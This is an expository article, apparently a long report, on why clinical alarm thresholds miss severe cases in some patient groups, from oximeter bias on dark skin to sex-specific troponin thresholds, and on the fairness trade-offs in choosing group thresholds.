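| Dark skin | 7.6% | 62.2% |

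For any one oximeter model, the missed-case rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. Still, a dark-skinned patient with the best model was less likely to get a falsely reassuring reading than a light-skinned patient with the worst. But models with few missed cases tended to have more false alarms, because they read low for everyone.

A small error can do a lot of harm because many readings fall close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, and an oximeter's readings average 92% with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the readings will be above a threshold of 94%. If darker skin raises the average by 1.5 points, to 93.5%, about 40% will be above it.

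Average error can even be smaller in the group that gets more of the dangerous readings. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises EquiOx, a study of intensive care patients in San Francisco. EquiOx included 631 people, 14% of them with dark skin, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*. The oximeters often read too low, and this error was smaller on darker skin. But readings that were too high, the dangerous kind, were more common on dark skin.

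Martin and colleagues found that all five oximeters they tested read too low when oxygen was plentiful and too high when it was scarce. Darker skin pushed readings up, which made them more accurate in well patients and less accurate in ill ones. Averaging the results over mostly well patients will therefore hide the overestimates in ill ones.

A hospital could raise the oxygen threshold for dark-skinned patients, which would offset the average error and reduce missed cases. But the size of the error depends on the oximeter model and the true saturation, so Martin and colleagues concluded that no single rule would suit every device. The oximeters also tended to be worse at separating low from adequate oxygen on darker skin. A higher threshold doesn't correct this, so catching more cases this way would also cause more false alarms.

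Comparing patients with their own baseline would not solve the problem either if the sensor understates changes. Sleep clinics often count pauses in breathing by looking for dips in blood oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, of the breathing events recorded by airflow measurements, this method detected about 20% fewer in Black participants than in white ones. This gap would be expected if skin pigment makes each dip look shallower, and it could make sleep apnoea seem milder than it is.

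Improving the sensor is the better fix. Ordinary oximeters use light sources that emit a range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs some of these more than others. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, used a mathematical model to argue that light of a single wavelength could greatly reduce the error. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), a pilot study of such a device, found almost no difference between dark and light skin. The device is a prototype that regulators have not approved for clinical use.

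Improved conventional sensors are closer to clinical use. In July 2026 Philips (2026) announced US clearance of a redesigned clip sensor whose accuracy, by the company's figures, varied by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin at oxygen saturations of 85% to 100%. These figures are encouraging, but they come from studies in which researchers deliberately lower participants' oxygen. Martin and colleagues found that overall accuracy, the usual measure in such tests, barely reflected differences that caused many missed cases. Hospitals need to know each model's missed-case rate by skin tone in real patients.

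Regulators have been slow to require such evidence. Martin and colleagues point out that the current international standard requires data from only 10 people and has no requirement on skin tone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing on a range of skin tones in 2013 but did not make it compulsory. In an analysis described by Sleep Review, only 25% of the FDA clearance summaries published since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

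The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), new draft guidance, is much more demanding. It recommends at least 150 healthy participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and at least 3,000 paired measurements. But it is non-binding and applies only to oximeters intended for medical purposes. It would allow a difference in average error of 1.5 percentage points between dark and light skin, about the largest that Martin and colleagues observed. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the guidance with an oximeter that misses far more cases on dark skin than on light skin.

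The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the FDA had made finishing it a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

### A poor stand-in for severity

An accurate measurement can still mislead if it is only loosely related to the danger. In anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict their food, much of the danger comes from malnutrition, which can slow the heart, lower blood pressure and disturb the balance of minerals in the blood. Doctors have long used low body weight to identify severe cases, but weight indicates malnutrition reliably only if people start from similar weights.

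A person with atypical anorexia nervosa has lost a lot of weight and has the other features of anorexia, but is not underweight. Someone 1.70 metres tall who goes from 95 kg to 65 kg has lost 32% of their weight, but their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is 22.5, in the middle of the healthy range. Another person of the same height who goes from 55 kg to 50 kg has lost only 9%, but has an index of 17.3 and counts as underweight. An alarm based on weight would flag the second person and miss the first.

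In 2019 Andrea Garber and colleagues compared 50 patients with atypical anorexia and 66 with anorexia nervosa, aged 12 to 24, all in hospital as part of a refeeding trial. The two groups had similar pulse rates on admission, and the atypical group scored worse on a questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms. Patients who had lost weight faster had slower pulses, whatever their current weight. Those who had lost more weight, or had been losing it for longer, had less phosphate in their blood. Low phosphate can become dangerous when a malnourished person starts to eat again.

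The study shows that people of normal weight can be as medically unstable as underweight people. It cannot show how often this happens, because every participant was already in hospital. Hospitals also commonly admit patients for a slow pulse, which may partly explain why the two groups had similar pulse rates.

Raising the weight threshold enough to catch the person with a body mass index of 22.5 would also flag a large part of the healthy population. A clinic would do better to replace current weight with the amount and speed of weight loss, which compares the person with their own baseline, as with blood pressure. It would also need to measure pulse, blood pressure and blood minerals directly, because two people who have lost the same share of their weight may be in very different condition.

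### A sign the rule does not read

Some patients have symptoms that the alarm doesn't check for. Chest pain is the best-known symptom of a heart attack, and it usually prompts a quick electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. But some people having a heart attack feel breathless, nauseated, faint or unusually weak without any chest pain, so a rule triggered only by chest pain misses them.

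In 2000, John Canto and colleagues studied the records of 434,877 people with confirmed heart attacks in US hospitals and found that a third had no chest pain when they arrived. These patients were older on average than those with chest pain, and more likely to be women or to have diabetes. They took about 8 hours to reach hospital, compared with 5 for the others. Doctors had diagnosed a heart attack by admission in only 22% of them, compared with 50% of patients with chest pain. In hospital, 23% of them died, compared with 9% of those with chest pain.

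Not all of that difference is due to missed alarms, because older and sicker people are more likely to die of any heart attack. The records also leave out unconfirmed heart attacks, so the true share without chest pain may have been higher. The figures are also old. Doctors now find many more heart attacks with sensitive blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but these tests help patients without chest pain only if something else prompts a doctor to order one.

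A hospital that lowered its chest pain threshold to the slightest discomfort would still miss heart attacks in patients who have no chest pain. To catch those cases, it has to add another signal, for example by giving an electrocardiogram to older patients who arrive breathless or after fainting. Most patients tested under this rule will not be having a heart attack, so it will also cause false alarms. The hospital should therefore choose which symptoms to add by how many severe cases each one catches per extra test.

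The same limit applies to the revised triage rules for older people in Taiwan. Su and colleagues warn that some patients may still get worse and need critical care even though their complaint puts them in the least urgent levels and their vital signs are within the new thresholds.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Example | Main repair | What moving the threshold can do |
|---|---|---|---|
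| Unusual baseline | Pressure of 112 in someone who usually has 160 | Compare with the person's own baseline | Catch some cases, while flagging healthy people with low baselines |
| Weak response | Sepsis without fever | Move the threshold if some response remains; otherwise add a signal | Catch weak responses, but not absent ones |
| Sensor error | Oximeter that reads high on dark skin | Correct or replace the sensor | Offset the average error, but not the loss of accuracy |
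| Poor stand-in | Normal weight after severe weight loss | Replace the measure | Very little, except by flagging many healthy people |
| Unread sign | Heart attack without chest pain | Add a signal | Nothing |

A hospital can identify the cause by reviewing the cases it missed. If a more accurate instrument would have given an abnormal reading, the sensor is at fault. If the reading was correct but far from the patient's usual one, the hospital needs a baseline for each patient. If the reading was correct and close to the usual one, staff can look for a medicine or condition that suppresses the response, and then for symptoms or test results that the rule did not use.

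Several causes of normal readings often affect the same person. Suppose an 80-year-old with high blood pressure takes a beta-blocker and develops sepsis. The systolic pressure falls from 160 to 112, the pulse stays at 80 and the temperature reaches 37.6°C. If the patient is alert and the breathing rate and oxygen readings are in the healthy range, the NEWS2 score is 0, so lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 would not help. Comparing the blood pressure with the patient's usual level would reveal the fall, but if nobody had recorded that level, a blood test might be the only warning.

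## Choosing a threshold for a group

A hospital may find that its alarm misses too many severe cases in one group and that a different threshold would help. It then has to decide where to put the new threshold. There are four common rules, and each makes something different equal across groups:

- Equal risk: staff flag anyone whose chance of being a severe case reaches a set level, such as 5%.
- Equal sensitivity: the alarm catches the same share of severe cases in every group.
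- Equal false-alarm rate: the alarm flags the same share of non-severe cases in every group.
- Equal centile: the threshold sits at the same point in each group's healthy range, such as the reading that 95% of its healthy members fall below.

The centile rule is the easiest to apply because it needs only healthy people's readings. Denmark, for example, judges the growth of every fetus against Scandinavian data. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) warn that this can make healthy fetuses in some groups, such as those of Southeast Asian descent, look too small, which leads to needless tests and worry. A separate growth chart for each population would put the cut-off at the same centile in all. Doctors have rescaled several other thresholds in similar ways.

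When most non-severe cases are healthy people, equal centiles also produce roughly equal false-alarm rates. But the rule does not depend on how severe cases score, so it cannot guarantee that the alarm catches them.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The equal-risk rule comes from comparing the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a case is severe, C_FN the cost of missing a severe case and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs *p* × C_FN on average, while raising an alarm costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The alarm is the better choice when

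*p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should flag patients whose risk is at least 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Of 20 patients at exactly that risk, on average one is severely ill and 19 are not, so flagging all 20 is as bad as flagging none. Conversely, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a doctor who treats patients whose risk is at least 5% is in effect judging a missed disease to be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

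C_FN should include only the harm that an alarm could have prevented. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* derives the threshold from the values of all four possible results. The threshold depends only on how much better it is to catch a severe case than to miss it, and how much better it is to leave a non-severe case alone than to flag it. A group's threshold should be higher if its patients would gain less from treatment, because missing them does less preventable harm, and lower if they would deteriorate faster before the next check.

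Every threshold implies how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio. In the Birmingham records, the risk was about 0.8% at a NEWS2 score of 5 and 0.4% at a score of 4. A hospital that calls for an urgent review at 5 but not at 4 is acting as if a miss were between about 125 and 250 times as bad as a false alarm. The actual ratio is probably lower, because timely treatment makes the recorded risks understate the real ones.

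People can disagree widely about the right ratio. For scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that rating a future reoffender as low-risk is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as the opposite error. A ratio of 2.6 puts the threshold at 28%, and a ratio of 15 puts it at about 6%, so it makes sense to try several ratios and see how much the threshold changes.

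### One level of risk, different readings

If a score is calibrated within each group, the same risk threshold works for every group. The raw reading that corresponds to that threshold can still differ between groups, because the same reading may mean a different risk in each.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when designers keep characteristics such as race out of a decision. One of its examples is diabetes screening, where a common recommendation is to test adults whose risk is at least 1.5%. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than White Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that uses only those two factors underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. In the paper's analysis, the model's 1.5% threshold works like a 3% threshold for Asian patients and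 a 1% threshold for White patients. By the cost rule, a missed case then counts as much as 32 needless tests if the patient is Asian, but 99 if White.

An earlier version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), includes a similar example from Florida, where courts used a risk score that ignored sex. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5.

Correcting such errors sometimes makes little practical difference. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race and estimated that including race would raise the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. The two models gave 94% of people the same recommendation, and most of the others were so close to the threshold that screening would bring them little net gain or loss. Correcting the threshold matters much more when a group's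 readings are further from the typical range.

### A shifted group and a blunted group

Suppose an alarm scores each patient, and the scores of severe and non-severe cases each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among typical patients, non-severe cases average 0 and severe cases average 2. The threshold is 1.

The threshold is one standard deviation below the average score of typical severe cases. About 84% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the alarm catches about 84% of these cases. The threshold is also one standard deviation above the average score of non-severe cases, so the alarm flags about 16% of them.

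Two atypical groups have the same threshold. In the shifted group, every score is 1 point lower than usual, as might happen when people's healthy readings are unusual. In the blunted group, healthy scores are normal, but severe illness raises them by 0.5 points instead of 2, as might happen when a drug suppresses the body's response.

| Group | Non-severe average | Severe average | Sensitivity at a threshold of 1 | False-alarm rate |
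|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Shifted | −1 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Blunted | 0 | 0.5 | 31% | 16% |

Moving the shifted group's threshold to 0 restores a sensitivity of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. In the blunted group, the threshold has to fall to −0.5 to catch 84% of severe cases, and the alarm then flags 69% of non-severe ones.

To apply the equal-risk rule, a hospital also needs the base rate. Suppose 5% of each group is severely ill and a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. With these bell curves, the odds that a patient with score *x* is severely ill are

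odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × e^(*d*(*x* − *m*))

where *d* is the gap between the group's two averages and *m* is the midpoint between them. At the midpoint, the exponential term equals 1 and the patient's risk is simply the base rate of 5%. This happens to be the level at which the cost rule starts to flag patients, so each group's threshold should be at its midpoint: 1 for typical patients, 0 for the shifted group and 0.25 for the blunted group.

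All four rules therefore choose a threshold of 0 for the shifted group. They disagree about the blunted group, shown here per 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are severely ill:

| Rule for the blunted group | Threshold | Sensitivity | Severe cases missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false-alarm rate or centile | 1 | 31% | 35 | 151 | 808 |
| Equal risk | 0.25 | 60% | 20 | 381 | 762 |
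| Equal sensitivity | −0.5 | 84% | 8 | 657 | 808 |

Equal risk has the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms because the rule minimises that total. Compared with equal risk, equal sensitivity catches 12 more severe cases and causes 276 more false alarms, or about 23 for each extra case. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, but not if it is as bad as 19.

In 1,000 typical patients, the total cost is 301. No threshold can bring the blunted group's cost close to that, because its severe and non-severe cases have similar scores. The shifted group's cost falls from 497 to 301 when its threshold moves from 1 to 0. Without an alarm, the 50 missed cases would cost 950, so moving the threshold raises the alarm's benefit from 453 to 649. That is a 43% increase, far more than the 0.2% in the diabetes study.

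### Why the rules conflict

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can almost never be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups at the same time. The proof concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, severe cases have the same average score in both groups, and non-severe cases also have the same average score in both groups.

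A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let severe cases have an average risk score of *a* and non-severe cases an average of *b*. If the score is calibrated, a group's overall average equals its base rate *p*:

*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

which rearranges to

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *a*)

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. If the conditions hold only approximately, the base rates must still be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

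Chouldechova found a similar conflict for decisions made with a threshold. The false-alarm rate depends on the base rate *p*, the sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct, known as the positive predictive value (PPV):

false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

Two groups with different base rates but the same PPV cannot also have the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives a medical example. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a PPV of 50% in a group where 20% of patients have the disease, and about 63% in a group where 30% do. For each result, positive or negative, to indicate the same risk of disease in both groups, the false-alarm rate in the higher-risk group would have to rise to about 39%.

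This conflict was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used by Florida courts. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developers replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Both findings were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal PPVs could not also have equal error rates.

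In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) avoid the conflict by replacing calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning. Spanning is less useful for an alarm that follows the cost rule, which requires a score of 5% to mean a 5% risk.

Even though the typical and blunted groups both have a base rate of 5%, a calibrated score still separates severe from non-severe cases better among typical patients. Giving everyone a score of 5% would satisfy all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but the score would be useless.

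*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how group thresholds can equalise error rates. The paper calls equal sensitivity "equal opportunity", and calls it "equalized odds" when false-alarm rates are equal too. With a continuous score, one threshold per group is enough to equalise sensitivity, but equalising both rates is harder.

Hardt and colleagues explain this with the ROC curve, a graph of the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Even with separate thresholds, two groups can have the same pair of rates only where their curves meet. The typical and shifted groups have identical curves, so a new threshold for one of them can equalise both rates. The blunted group's curve lies below theirs and meets it only where the alarm flags nobody or everybody.

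Hardt and colleagues get round this by choosing at random between two thresholds for some patients. But this limits every group to the performance that the worst group's curve allows. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, matching the blunted group would reduce sensitivity for typical patients from 84% to 31%, so a hospital would let typical patients die without helping anyone in the blunted group.

Developers still use group thresholds because they can add them to a finished model without retraining it, which makes the method attractive to clinics with few resources. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) describes the method for models that predict who will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. The software that sets the thresholds can also randomise between them, so a hospital should check whether it does before using it for emergency alarms.

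### The objection to equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfairness, because they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose two groups have the same score curves as typical patients but base rates of 1% and 20%. A hospital flags everyone whose risk is at least 5%:

| Base rate | Threshold on the score | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
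|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.83 | 57% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.22 | 96% | 41% |

The alarm misses 43% of severe cases in one group and 4% in the other, even though the score works equally well in both and the hospital applies the same standard to every patient. To equalise sensitivity, the hospital would have to flag patients below 5% risk in the first group, ignore patients above 5% risk in the second, or do both. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The fairness of a threshold depends on how it treats people close to it, while error rates also depend on people far from it.

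Screening for lung cancer is a real example. Coots and colleagues applied a 2% risk threshold to people in a large US screening trial and calculated what it would take to bring every group's missed-case rate to about 15%:

| Group | Missed-case rate at a 2% risk threshold | Threshold for a missed-case rate of about 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
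| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

Equalising sensitivity across groups would raise the threshold for Black patients and miss more of their cancers, although Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer among US men. It would also send lower-risk Hispanic and Asian patients for scans that could lead to painful biopsies or surgery. Coots and colleagues conclude that equalising error rates can harm people in every group.

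A hospital can equalise error rates by using worse information. In the Florida data, Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred Black defendants' risk scores until their false-alarm rate fell to the White rate. The blurred scores ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender only 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

These are convincing arguments against making equal error rates a goal, but much weaker ones for ignoring a high missed-case rate, because that rate can have causes that calibration does not reveal.

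### What calibration can hide

A calibrated score can be useless. Suppose 2% of a group is severely ill and the alarm gives every member a score of 2%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but with a 5% threshold the alarm never sounds, so it misses every severe case. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood. Its scores can be calibrated even though it refuses loans to reliable borrowers in poor areas.

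The blunted group comes close to this. If its base rate were 2% instead of 5%, the equal-risk rule would catch only 5% of its severe cases, compared with 70% in a typical group with the same base rate. The rule would still minimise the total cost, given the score and the assumed cost ratio. But few hospitals would accept an alarm that missed 19 out of 20 severe cases in one group, and they would discover the problem by looking at the missed-case rate.

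Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring equal performance in every group gives designers a reason to collect better data, because a weak score becomes their problem as well as the group's. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal error rates do not prove that a score is weaker in one group. In the Florida data, Black defendants had a much higher false-alarm rate than White defendants, but the score ranked both groups about equally accurately (76% against 75%). Auditors can address this objection by comparing how well the score ranks cases within each group, which depends much less on base rates than error rates do.

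Calibration also depends on having recorded the right outcome. Coots and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical spending and was calibrated for both Black and White patients. But hospitals spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so at the score that qualified people for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Equal sensitivity would have the same fault if auditors also counted severe cases by spending. The centile rule avoids it only if someone can identify healthy people without using the same records.

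Statistics alone cannot always show whether a gap needs correcting. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical scores, outcomes and group memberships. In one, the score uses group membership to adjust predicted risk. In the other, it uses a characteristic, such as income, that directly affects the outcome and differs between the groups. Someone might reasonably object to the first score and accept the second, but no test of the data could distinguish them. A hospital therefore has to examine the missed cases before deciding that a group's lower scores are misleading.

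### A rule for deadly misses

When a missed case can be fatal, the best starting point is to calibrate scores within each group and flag patients at the same risk in every group, choosing that risk without understating the harm of a preventable death. If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should flag patients from a risk of 0.5%. In the bell-curve example with a 5% base rate, the alarm would catch more than 98% of typical severe cases, with a false-alarm rate of 57%. It would flag practically everyone in the blunted group, so the score would be almost useless there, and staff would do better to examine every patient or use another test.

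The hospital can then add a minimum sensitivity for every group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a "minimum rate constraint" and proposes it as an alternative to strict equality. A designer can move closer to strict equality by making the best-served group worse off, but this does not help meet a minimum. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing the measure that matches the decision. Sensitivity suits an alarm because a patient whose case is missed does not get the help the alarm was supposed to bring.

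Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 80% and a miss is again treated as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The typical and shifted groups already exceed that minimum at their equal-risk thresholds, so their thresholds stay the same. The blunted group's threshold falls from 0.25 to −0.34, which raises its sensitivity from 60% to 80% and its false-alarm rate from 40% to 63%. At that threshold, the hospital is in effect treating a missed case in the blunted group as about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. Publishing that number would let staff and patients judge whether the exception is reasonable.

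The new, lower threshold flags 64% of the blunted group and catches 80% of its severe cases, only 16 percentage points more than flagging the same share of patients at random would catch. It is worth using as a temporary measure, but the hospital should look for a better signal. If the group is small, the hospital may also have too few severe cases to be sure that the alarm meets the minimum.

Whether a minimum sensitivity is justified depends partly on who bears the burden of false alarms. In lung cancer screening, a minimum of 85% would lower the thresholds for Hispanic and Asian patients to about 1.1% and 1.3% while leaving the others at 2%. No group would lose sensitivity, but the additional low-risk patients would themselves face the scans and biopsies, so Coots and colleagues' objection still applies. The case for a minimum is stronger on a hospital ward, where a false alarm usually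 means an extra examination and mainly takes up staff time.

Patients may have to compete for limited staff time, however, and Paulus and Kent argue that fairness between groups matters most when they do. When there is enough care for everyone, patients and doctors both want the most accurate prediction, but when care is scarce, each patient benefits from a higher score. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers what to do when a service lacks the resources to use the threshold that the cost rule recommends. Raising every group's threshold to the same higher level may give the greatest total benefit. Keeping the worst-served group's threshold closer to the recommended level can give that group more benefit but reduce the total. The paper suggests plotting the combinations of thresholds for which neither the total nor the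 worst-served group's benefit can improve without reducing the other, so that the people responsible can see the trade-offs.

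## What happened when medicine rescaled its thresholds

Researchers have fitted medical thresholds to particular groups in two ways. Some applied the centile rule, measuring healthy members of the group and setting the threshold at the edge of their range. Others studied which readings came before death or serious illness in that group, a method that needs far more data because severe cases are rare.

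### A maternity score based on healthy women

During pregnancy, the normal pulse rises, while normal temperature and oxygen saturation fall a little. Gerry, Bedford and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a national maternity early warning score*, used measurements from 1,041 women at three UK centres to build a score for England. The women had been healthy before pregnancy and were each expecting one baby. Researchers measured them every four to six weeks during pregnancy and for two weeks after the birth.

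The score bases its thresholds on the distribution of readings at 34 weeks. A reading below the 1st centile or above the 99th gets 2 points, and one between the 1st and 5th or between the 95th and 99th gets 1. For oxygen saturation, only low readings count, with thresholds at the 2nd and 10th centiles. The points for the six signs add up to between 0 and 12, and a total of 2 triggers a call to a doctor.

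The resulting thresholds differ from those of NEWS2 in both directions:

| Reading | Points on NEWS2 | Points on the maternity score |
|---|---|---|
| 21 breaths a minute | 2 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation of 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Pulse of 105 | 1 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure of 108 | 1 | 0 |
| Pulse of 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Temperature of 37.7°C | 0 | 2 |
| Systolic pressure of 150 | 0 | 2 |
| Diastolic pressure of 98 | not used | 2 |

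A pregnant woman with the first four readings would score 5 on NEWS2, enough for an urgent review, although all four are ordinary at 34 weeks. Another woman with a blood pressure of 150/98 and no other unusual reading would score 0 on NEWS2 and 4 on the maternity score. High blood pressure in late pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, which can lead to seizures or a stroke, so it would be dangerous for staff to be reassured by her NEWS2 score.

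The choice of centiles almost fixes the alarm rate among healthy women. Each sign scores 0 in about 90% of healthy readings, 1 in about 8% and 2 in about 2%. If the six signs varied independently, the chance of a total below 2 would be

0.9^6 + 6 × 0.08 × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.53 + 0.28 = 0.81

That predicts an alarm for 19% of healthy sets of readings, and Gerry and colleagues found 18%. The Irish and Scottish maternity scores, which also raise an alarm at 2 points, would have flagged 38% and 32% of the same sets. Over a whole pregnancy, 30% of the women would have set off the new alarm at least once, compared with 61% for the Irish score and 54% for the Scottish one.

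Many of the extra alarms came from changes that are normal in pregnancy. The Irish score gave points to 28% of breathing rates and 21% of pulse readings, but only 3% of diastolic pressures. Its alarm rate rose during pregnancy and reached 43% at 34 weeks, while the new score's rate stayed fairly level. Gerry and colleagues worry that so many alarms would tire midwives and weaken their response.

A healthy range can also change within days. After birth the pulse falls, and the pregnancy thresholds would have flagged 30% of readings in the first two weeks. Almost all the pulse alerts were for a slow pulse. Gerry and colleagues therefore lowered the pulse thresholds for this period, so that a reading of 60 scores 0 instead of 2, and the alarm rate returned to 18%. They left the temperature thresholds alone because changing them made almost no difference.

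All these figures are about false alarms. Too few women in the study became seriously ill to measure the score's sensitivity. The new score treats a wider range of breathing rates and higher pulse readings as normal than the Irish and Scottish scores do, so it may miss some cases. A woman with an early infection could breathe 21 times a minute, have a pulse of 110 and still score 0. Gerry and colleagues call for a large study of outcomes, and they note that 85% of the women were White. The NHS nevertheless planned to introduce the score across England. That is defensible because the older scores rested mostly on clinical opinion, but hospitals should count missed cases from the start.

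### Testing the centile method against outcomes

There is some evidence that centile thresholds can find ill patients. In *Manual centile-based early warning scores derived from statistical distributions*, Watkinson, Pimentel and colleagues (2018) set thresholds from 301,644 sets of readings in Oxford hospitals without using patients' outcomes. They then tested how well the resulting score predicted cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within 24 hours in 53,395 later admissions. With added points for patients receiving oxygen, the score ranked a set of readings that preceded one of these events above one that did not about 87% of the time. NEWS, whose designers had known patients' outcomes, did equally well.

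The right thresholds depend on how staff take the readings. An earlier version of the score used centiles from bedside monitors, which record breathing continuously. It gave no points for 25 breaths a minute, while the newer version, based on nurses' counts, gave 2. On the nurses' readings, the earlier version ranked patients correctly only 81% of the time, and its breathing thresholds accounted for most of the gap between it and the newer version. A hospital that replaces manual counts with sensors may therefore need to reset its thresholds, even if its patients are the same.

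The Oxford result does not validate the maternity score. Watkinson and colleagues took their centiles from hospital patients, many of them ill, and tested their score on similar patients. If severe illness changes pregnant women's readings less than it changes other people's, thresholds based on centiles from healthy women will give a tolerable alarm rate but still miss many severe cases.

### Separate heart-attack thresholds for women and men

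The best-studied group thresholds are for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The standard threshold is the 99th centile of troponin levels in healthy people. Healthy women have less troponin than healthy men, so a threshold based on both sexes together is too high for women and too low for men.

Researchers can't easily set the troponin threshold for heart attacks from outcomes. Mills, Newby and colleagues explain in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* that no gold standard for heart attacks is independent of troponin. If the threshold is too high for women, a woman whose troponin is below it does not officially have a heart attack, so an audit of confirmed heart attacks will not count her as a missed case.

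The definition comes from four international heart societies. Its 2018 edition recommended separate thresholds for women and men with high-sensitivity tests, which can measure very small amounts of troponin. Health systems can be slow to adopt such recommendations, and in 2019 most still used one threshold for everyone. The August 2026 edition makes separate thresholds part of the definition of heart injury.

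Age affects troponin about as much as sex does, yet no test has an approved age-adjusted threshold. Among patients with a possible heart attack, about 1 in 3 of those over 75 have a raised level, compared with 1 in 20 of those under 50. Mills and colleagues point out that the studies used to approve tests usually include too few very young or very old people to set separate limits. It is also hard to decide who counts as healthy at 80, because many older people have undiagnosed heart or kidney disease. A threshold based on their readings could class levels raised by disease as normal.

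### What a Scottish trial found

A large trial called High-STEACS tested separate troponin thresholds for women and men in ten Scottish hospitals. According to its main report, *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, every hospital began with an older troponin test. Five were then randomly assigned to switch to a high-sensitivity test early, and the other five to switch late. The old test had one threshold for everyone, 40 or 50 ng/l depending on the hospital. The new thresholds were 16 ng/l for women and 34 ng/l for men.

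Laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout the trial, but doctors saw only the result of the test in use at the time. Researchers could therefore identify the patients whom only the new test flagged, and compare the outcomes of those tested before the switch with those tested after it.

Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) analysed the results for 48,282 patients by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. The number of women with detected heart injury rose by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991, and the number of men rose by 6%, from 5,068 to 5,369. With the new thresholds, the test found heart injury in 22% of the women and 21% of the men.

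Doctors reviewed the records and reached a diagnosis for 1,270 of the 1,470 additional women. About a third of these women had the usual kind of heart attack, in which a clot blocks an artery. Another 15% had a heart attack brought on by a different illness, such as one that starves the heart of oxygen. More than half had heart damage from causes other than a heart attack. The new test and thresholds increased diagnoses of the usual kind of heart attack by 25% in women and 6% in men.

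Judging by the typical levels in the trial, the lower threshold for women accounts for about 60% of the additional detections, and the new test's greater sensitivity accounts for the rest. About 900 of the 1,470 additional women had troponin between 16 and 26 ng/l, below the 26 ng/l that would have been the common threshold for the new test. The new test would have found the other 570 or so even with the common threshold.

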